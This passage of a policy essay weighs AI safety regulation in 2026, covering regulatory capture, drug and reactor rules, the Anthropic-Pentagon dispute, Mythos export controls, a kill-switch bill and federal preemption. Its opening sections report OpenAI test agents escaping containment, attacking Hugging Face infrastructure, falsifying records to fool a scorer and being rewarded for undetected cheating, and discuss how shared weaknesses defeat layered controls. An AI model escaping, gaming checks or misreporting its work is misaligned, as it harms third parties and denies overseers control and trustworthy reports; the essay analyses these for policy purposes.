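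The worst scenarios usually involve AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can follow. Newsbomb's *WSJ*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks claims that this has already begun don't hold up to scrutiny. It also cites a study by about two dozen academics who found that even the most advanced systems couldn't do the original research that self-improvement would require. If they are right, people have more time than Wang and Hinton suggest. But the study tested existing systems, and models' abilities have changed a lot from year to year.

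Market pressure might also make a sudden catastrophe less likely. An essay in Hyperdimensional argues that customers will insist on keeping AI agents apart. The owner of a chip factory, for example, will want guarantees that an agent working there can't pass the factory's secrets to a competitor. Developers will therefore limit what each agent knows, so no single system will know everything. The essay makes an exception for biology, where an AI might plausibly design a weapon that could wipe out humanity.

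This is a sensible account of what customers want, but their demand gives a developer only a reason to build better barriers, not the knowledge to build them. OpenAI also wanted its agents to stay apart, and 1,200 of them found a way to share information. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that they could contain their agents, and that researchers didn't expect better security alone to solve the problem.

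### Whether people are learning from these errors

The Breakthrough Journal compares the incidents with test flights, in which engineers push a new aircraft to its limits so that it fails before any passengers board. The article says every prominent incident happened in that kind of test, and that nobody has clear evidence of dangerous behaviour in released models with reasonable safeguards. OpenAI's results partly support this. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and controls, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases more than a hundredfold.

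The comparison with test flights is imperfect, because a test pilot has accepted the danger and flies well away from other people, whereas Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A hundredfold reduction in the rate of attacks is also less reassuring if customers use the product far more than the company tests it. If they ran 1,000 times as many tasks like those in the test, there would be ten times as many attacks, unless another safeguard stopped them.

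Even so, the errors were survivable. Nobody died, and the losses were small. Both OpenAI and the outside investigators published a great deal about what went wrong, so other developers can now look for the same faults in their own systems. Wildavsky would have recognised this as the kind of learning that makes people safer.

Many researchers worry that the agents may have been learning too. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the July message board came from a model it had trained while the earlier board was running. It doesn't claim that the model learned to set up a board in that training, but the Breakthrough Journal, which is hardly alarmist, says training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. A boiler explosion doesn't make faults in later boilers harder to find, but if training rewards agents for getting round a safeguard, each small failure may make the next one harder to spot.

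This makes the falsified records a particular concern. In July the investigators could still work out what had happened, partly because the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to deceive people. More capable agents that did try to deceive people might leave fewer traces, and engineers could then mistake a failure for a success.

OpenAI plans to rely on several independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them. If three controls each fail one time in ten and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together only one time in 1,000. But in July, the agents used the same software service both to communicate and to escape. When controls share a weakness, an agent that finds it can defeat them all, and the chance of total failure may be closer to one in ten.

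Whether developers fix such weaknesses depends partly on who gets to look for them. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could study, kept its own response to the incident out of their inquiry, and could remove anything it hadn't made public. But it invited them back twice and gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts. They took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about what to write.

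METR has since called for more thorough investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted developers to give investigators the kind of access and independence that US air-crash investigators have. He thought the law should require this after any sufficiently serious incident if developers refused. As Cochrane says, aeroplanes became safer by trial and error, but that process included crash investigators who didn't need the airline's permission to examine the wreckage.

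## Would the state do better?

Officials can sometimes do what companies won't. Government air-crash investigators, for example, can examine wreckage without the airline's permission. But anyone who doubts that developers will restrain themselves should be equally ready to doubt the state. Companies may persuade a regulator to protect them from competitors, a cautious regulator may cause more deaths by delay than it prevents, and a politician may use a safety power to punish a company he dislikes.

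### Who gains from a rule

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits from it. A rule that keeps out newcomers may be worth millions of dollars to each existing firm while costing each customer only a few, so the firms lobby and the customers don't bother. Economists call the result *regulatory capture*. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many lorries, and tighter where railways made short hauls and so competed with lorries. States with better roads also had looser limits, so lobbying wasn't the whole explanation.

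Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that a regulation can draw support from both moral campaigners and businesses that profit from it. Baptists supported closing bars on Sundays on moral grounds, which made the law respectable. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same law because they profited when their legal competitors closed for the day. Critics of AI regulation cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and the largest developers as the bootleggers.

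SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, doesn't fit this story well. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported the bill. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the biggest companies and spared most of their smaller rivals, which is the reverse of what a company looking for protection from competitors would want.

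SB 813 is a better test, because its early version offered developers valuable immunity from some lawsuits. Legislators removed the immunity before the bill passed, which an industry that controlled them would not have wanted. Auditors may have gained more than developers, and so may be the bootleggers in California. SB 813 gives them a new line of business, and the register in its companion law could shield them from newcomers.

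Capture is more plausible in the campaign for a federal law, since a weak national law that displaced stricter state ones would save large developers money. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that favours light national rules over a patchwork of state ones. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei has since found it encouraging that other developers are adopting positions Anthropic has long advocated. A critic could take that as a sign either that Anthropic has persuaded them or that the developers are forming a cartel.

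Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants limits on the pace of AI progress to bind the whole industry. David McGarry, a free-market commentator, suspects that this amounts to a cartel. Citing the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks, he says it would protect Anthropic's market share from competition.

Whether the state would do better depends on the kind of limit it sets. Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 100 on some test and a rival's scores 80. If the law stopped everyone at 110, the rival could catch up. If the law let each company improve by 10 per cent a year, they would reach 110 and 88 after a year, and the rival could never overtake the leader. If the law required a $500 million licence, a start-up might never enter the market. McGarry's charge is therefore weak against a fixed cap and strong against an expensive licence. A company's profit from a rule also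 doesn't prove the rule is bad. Closing bars on Sundays may reduce drunkenness even if it makes bootleggers richer.

A regulator can also favour a company after the law has passed. The FRONTIER Act would give most of its new powers to the Department of Commerce, which already controls exports of advanced chips. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the handover doesn't prove favouritism. But supporters of the bill should want to know how the department would handle an investigation of a frontier AI developer.

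### What drug and reactor rules cost

Some officials want much stricter rules than the FRONTIER Act. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for a system like the one for new medicines, in which a developer would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. For decades, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decided which medicines Americans may buy, so economists have been able to measure some of the effects.

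In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many new drugs would have reached the market without the change. The actual number fell from more than 40 a year to about 16. He found little sign that the law had reduced the share of useless drugs, and estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all their spending on medicines.

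Peltzman's method cannot separate the law's effects from those of anything else that changed after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to correct for this in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain, which had milder rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. American regulation may explain the remaining twofold fall.

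Researchers could study delay more directly after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. On worst-case assumptions, they estimated that drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe took away at most 56,000 years. Even with the lowest estimate of the benefit and the highest estimate of the harm, patients gained 84,000 years.

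But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to prove unsafe later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of their data. The agency's most famous success came from refusing to hurry. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better safety evidence on thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Because of her caution, the United States had at most a few dozen cases. She was using the FDA's power to check safety, which it already had before Congress added the requirement that Peltzman criticised.

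Free-market writers often cite nuclear power as another warning about regulation. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors finished after the Three Mile Island accident typically cost nearly three times as much as those finished before it. Costs fell in South Korea, although other researchers have questioned those figures. Licensing is also expensive. The reactor company NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work applying to certify one design.

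Regulation isn't responsible for all of the rise in American nuclear construction costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the increase between 1976 and 1987. More than half came from expenses such as supervision and engineering services rather than equipment. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. Some of the supervision was a response to regulators, so nobody can cleanly separate the costs of regulation from the rest.

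If regulation did discourage nuclear power, it probably caused deaths. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by 2009, mostly by avoiding air pollution from coal.

The best-designed study of safety regulation is more favourable to the state. California's workplace inspectors choose some of the firms they visit at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) matched 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that weren't inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected firms and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

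So the evidence is much less favorable to requiring approval before sale than to inspecting companies while they work, which is a reason to prefer audits and incident reports to Hassett's proposal. Also, a drug trial tests whether one drug treats one disease, but people use a general-purpose AI model for thousands of things, and no trial could cover them all. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face either, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved.

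None of these studies measures how much a regulator does to prevent a catastrophe. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and the FDA can withdraw it. If an AI model had a one-in-1,000 chance of helping someone kill 100 million people, a year's delay that halved that risk would save 50,000 lives on average. An economist could not tell from any record of past approvals whether the delay had halved the risk.

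### A contract dispute with the Pentagon

Economists usually worry about regulatory capture and delay. The United States government's conduct towards Anthropic in 2026 raised an older libertarian fear that officials will use whatever powers they have against people who defy them.

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified military networks. It refused to let the military use Claude, its AI system, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Castro (2026) argues in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that this began as an ordinary disagreement between a buyer and a seller, in which the department could buy elsewhere and Anthropic could decline to sell.

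Instead, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, proposed using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to force Anthropic to supply its technology. Days later he declared the company a supply chain risk. A judge later observed that the first step treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the second as a danger to it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove them and barred contractors from using them in military work. Ball warned that this could stop a company like Microsoft from using Claude to maintain software it sold to the department.

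In *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, Mowshowitz put the libertarian objection in terms of property, arguing that the government was punishing a company for claiming the right to decide how others may use what it owns. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes a writer who thought the military shouldn't accept such conditions from a supplier, but still said the rational response was to cancel the contract.

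Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and it got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against it for criticising them, had given it no hearing and had gone beyond their powers. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the government's evidence was weak. Its whole technical case was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memo was based on the assumption that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery, a claim the government later dropped.

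A month later, three appeal judges in Washington ruled two to one for the department. According to the department's evidence, Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable to fear lives might be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. That risk is a good reason for an army not to depend on a product, but it would not justify driving the company out of civilian agencies, which the appeal ruling doesn't do.

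The difference came largely from the wording of the two laws. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not one. The other covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the motive. On that reading, the law could apply to almost any AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

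Anthropic asked the full appeal court in October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

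### Eighteen days without Mythos

While these cases were in court, another department, Commerce, acted against Anthropic's best models. The company had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, in April 2026. In early June it released a new version to selected organisations and a more restricted model, Fable 5, to everyone. On 12 June Commerce put both under export controls, and Anthropic switched them off for all its customers.

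The government imposed the controls because the models' safeguards could be bypassed. Mike Masnick (2026) wrote in Techdirt that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about the weakness. Anthropic said many openly available models had the same weakness. Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In return, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases. At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

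The shutdown may have done some good, because Anthropic added filters to block harmful requests and companies that were already using Mythos privately had more time to repair their software. But nobody knows whether it prevented an attack, and developers had no published standard for when a model would be banned or allowed back. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that passing the government's test depends at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety. They also warn that officials will act on the dangers they hear about, so a company that found a dangerous ability in its next model might prefer to keep quiet.

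Masnick criticized some investors who had supported Trump because they feared that the Biden administration would shut down powerful AI models. He thought they were remarkably relaxed when Trump did so. A presumption against state power is worth little if its supporters drop it when their own side is in office.

### A power to switch models off

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the government a standing power of this kind. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million from outside customers in the previous year. Their operators would have to keep the ability to shut them down,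 and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown.

Even someone who wants a minimal state would find it hard to object to the duty to keep a working off switch, since the owner still decides when to use it. The government's power to order a shutdown is harder to accept. Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials first, but they all serve the same president. Londono's condition that a judge review the case before a shutdown would involve someone the president can't dismiss.

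The bill may also not cover the kind of accident that inspired it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke out of such a test, and OpenAI had never released the main model involved.

The penalties would also affect companies unevenly. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. In August, OpenAI's revenue was running above $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, so it could ignore an order for some time and still make money. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day and would be ruined within weeks. A fine set as a share of revenue would deter both.

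### Vague powers and missing ones

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, thinks that people who want safety laws are naive about who will use them. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay from March 2026, he argued that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that a future leader could make them mean anything. If a model refused an order on moral grounds, for example, officials could call that autonomy risk and forbid the company to deploy the model. He pointed out that the government had already turned two laws on Anthropic that Congress wrote for other purposes, one to keep companies like Huawei out of military hardware and the other to run steel mills during the Korean War.

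Patel thinks the stakes will rise as AI gets cheaper. According to StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, he estimated that having AI watch every security camera in the United States would cost about $30 billion now but only $300 million within a few years. At that price, a developer's refusal to help might be one of the few obstacles left. At the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) likewise argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens free expression. He thought restraining the government was as urgent as restraining the companies.

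Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, answered that nobody sensible sorts policies by whether they mean more government or less. He thinks it matters how the government gets involved, on what terms and for what purpose. Ball goes further, arguing that undefined power is worse than bounded power because officials will interfere either way. Leicht and Phillips-Robins similarly advise libertarians to prepare a few precise interventions now for emergencies in which doing nothing won't be politically possible.

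The events of 2026 support Ball's premise. No federal law on frontier AI safety existed when Hegseth threatened Anthropic or when Commerce shut down Mythos. The lack of such a law didn't protect developers, because officials relied on older ones. But this doesn't answer Patel's point that a new law would give officials one more tool. If Congress passed the Kill Switch Act and left the older laws alone, a hostile official could threaten a developer with a shutdown order as well as with a supply chain designation, export controls or the Defense Production Act.

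The two rulings on Anthropic suggest how both could be right. The company won under the law that required an adversary and lost under the one that covered anybody, though its conduct was the same in both cases. The comparison is imperfect because Lin also relied on the Constitution, while the appeal judges rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. But the appeal judges said they did not disagree with her conclusions under her statute, so the narrower wording made a difference. By that standard, the FRONTIER Act's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are better than a phrase like "autonomy risk", because an official would find it harder to apply them to a disobedient company. The official could still exaggerate the probability of such a disaster, so it matters whether a court can check the evidence.

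Congress could also limit existing powers, for instance by adding the word "adversary" to the broader supply chain law or by requiring a published standard before the Commerce Department restricts a model in the United States. A libertarian could support either change without believing that AI is dangerous.

### One law or fifty

People who agree on how much government they want may still disagree about whether the federal government or the states should have the power. *Preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, divides free-market advocates more than almost any other issue in AI policy.

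Supporters of federal preemption fear that developers will have to obey fifty different sets of rules. McGarry, who wants Congress to resist the pessimists, calls a federal standard indispensable to American innovation. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, points to laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do it (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He expects small companies to suffer most, and some to withdraw from the most difficult states. A strict state can also impose its choices on people elsewhere who never voted for them, since a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state.

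The argument is strong for rules about how to build a model, because two states could require incompatible designs. It is weaker for disclosure rules. If California and Illinois both require a safety framework, a developer can publish a single one that meets the stricter state's rules. Even if each of the fifty states added $2 million a year in paperwork costs, the total of $100 million would be 0.25 per cent of $40 billion in revenue. That expense would ruin a start-up, but state frontier laws mostly exempt start-ups.

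Defenders of the states reply that a national mistake affects everyone, whereas a state's mistake affects fewer people and other states can learn from it. An industry would also have to capture fifty state legislatures instead of one federal agency. State judges make most of the common law, which many free-market writers prefer to statutes. A broad federal law could displace the lawsuits those writers rely on, although the FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable law in place.

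How much states can learn from each other depends on the harm. If one state restricts chatbots for children and its neighbour doesn't, researchers can compare what happens to the children. This comparison doesn't work for pandemics, because a model trained in California could help someone start an outbreak that spreads through Utah. States can still find out what an audit costs and whether it uncovers faults. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would divide responsibility in a similar way, leaving catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states.

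Fiefia's own bill shows how Washington can stop a state experiment without passing a law. HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a Utah House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by more than two to one, and he plans to bring the bill back.

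Congress has considered at least three versions of preemption since then. Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act, published in June, would have frozen state AI rules for three years. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that technology companies would use the freeze to have state protections struck down in court. Fiefia later said that three years was "a lifetime in AI". The two sponsors then wrote a narrower provision, section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act. In November, Trahan proposed a third version, which would set a minimum and let states go beyond it.

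| Version | What would happen to state rules | What it would mean for a law like HB 286 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Congress would override them for three years | It would probably have no effect until the freeze ended |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9(b) (July) | States couldn't add new duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports | It would lose its core but could keep its rules protecting children |
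| Trahan's outline (November) | Stricter state laws would stand and weaker ones would fall | It would survive wherever it was stricter than federal law |

A ceiling such as section 9(b) gives companies one set of rules, but if those rules are weak, no state can add stronger ones. A floor protects the states' experiments but does little about the patchwork, because developers still have to keep track of every state that goes further. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, suggests a compromise in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and courts would strike down state rules only where they directly conflicted with federal ones. This would probably be more acceptable to Schruers than to someone who thinks the strongest state protections already go too far.

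The November elections made a federal ceiling less likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and they will hold 30 governorships. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead with her version without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, says he would reject any bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.

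Free-market writers who wanted Congress to protect developers from California now face a Congress that may want stricter rules than California's. They still have Trump's veto, which Democrats could override only with about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. At the December debate that Keith describes, Fiefia and Butler both doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year, and Schruers wondered how comprehensive any law would be. Until a federal law passes, states can continue to write their own laws.
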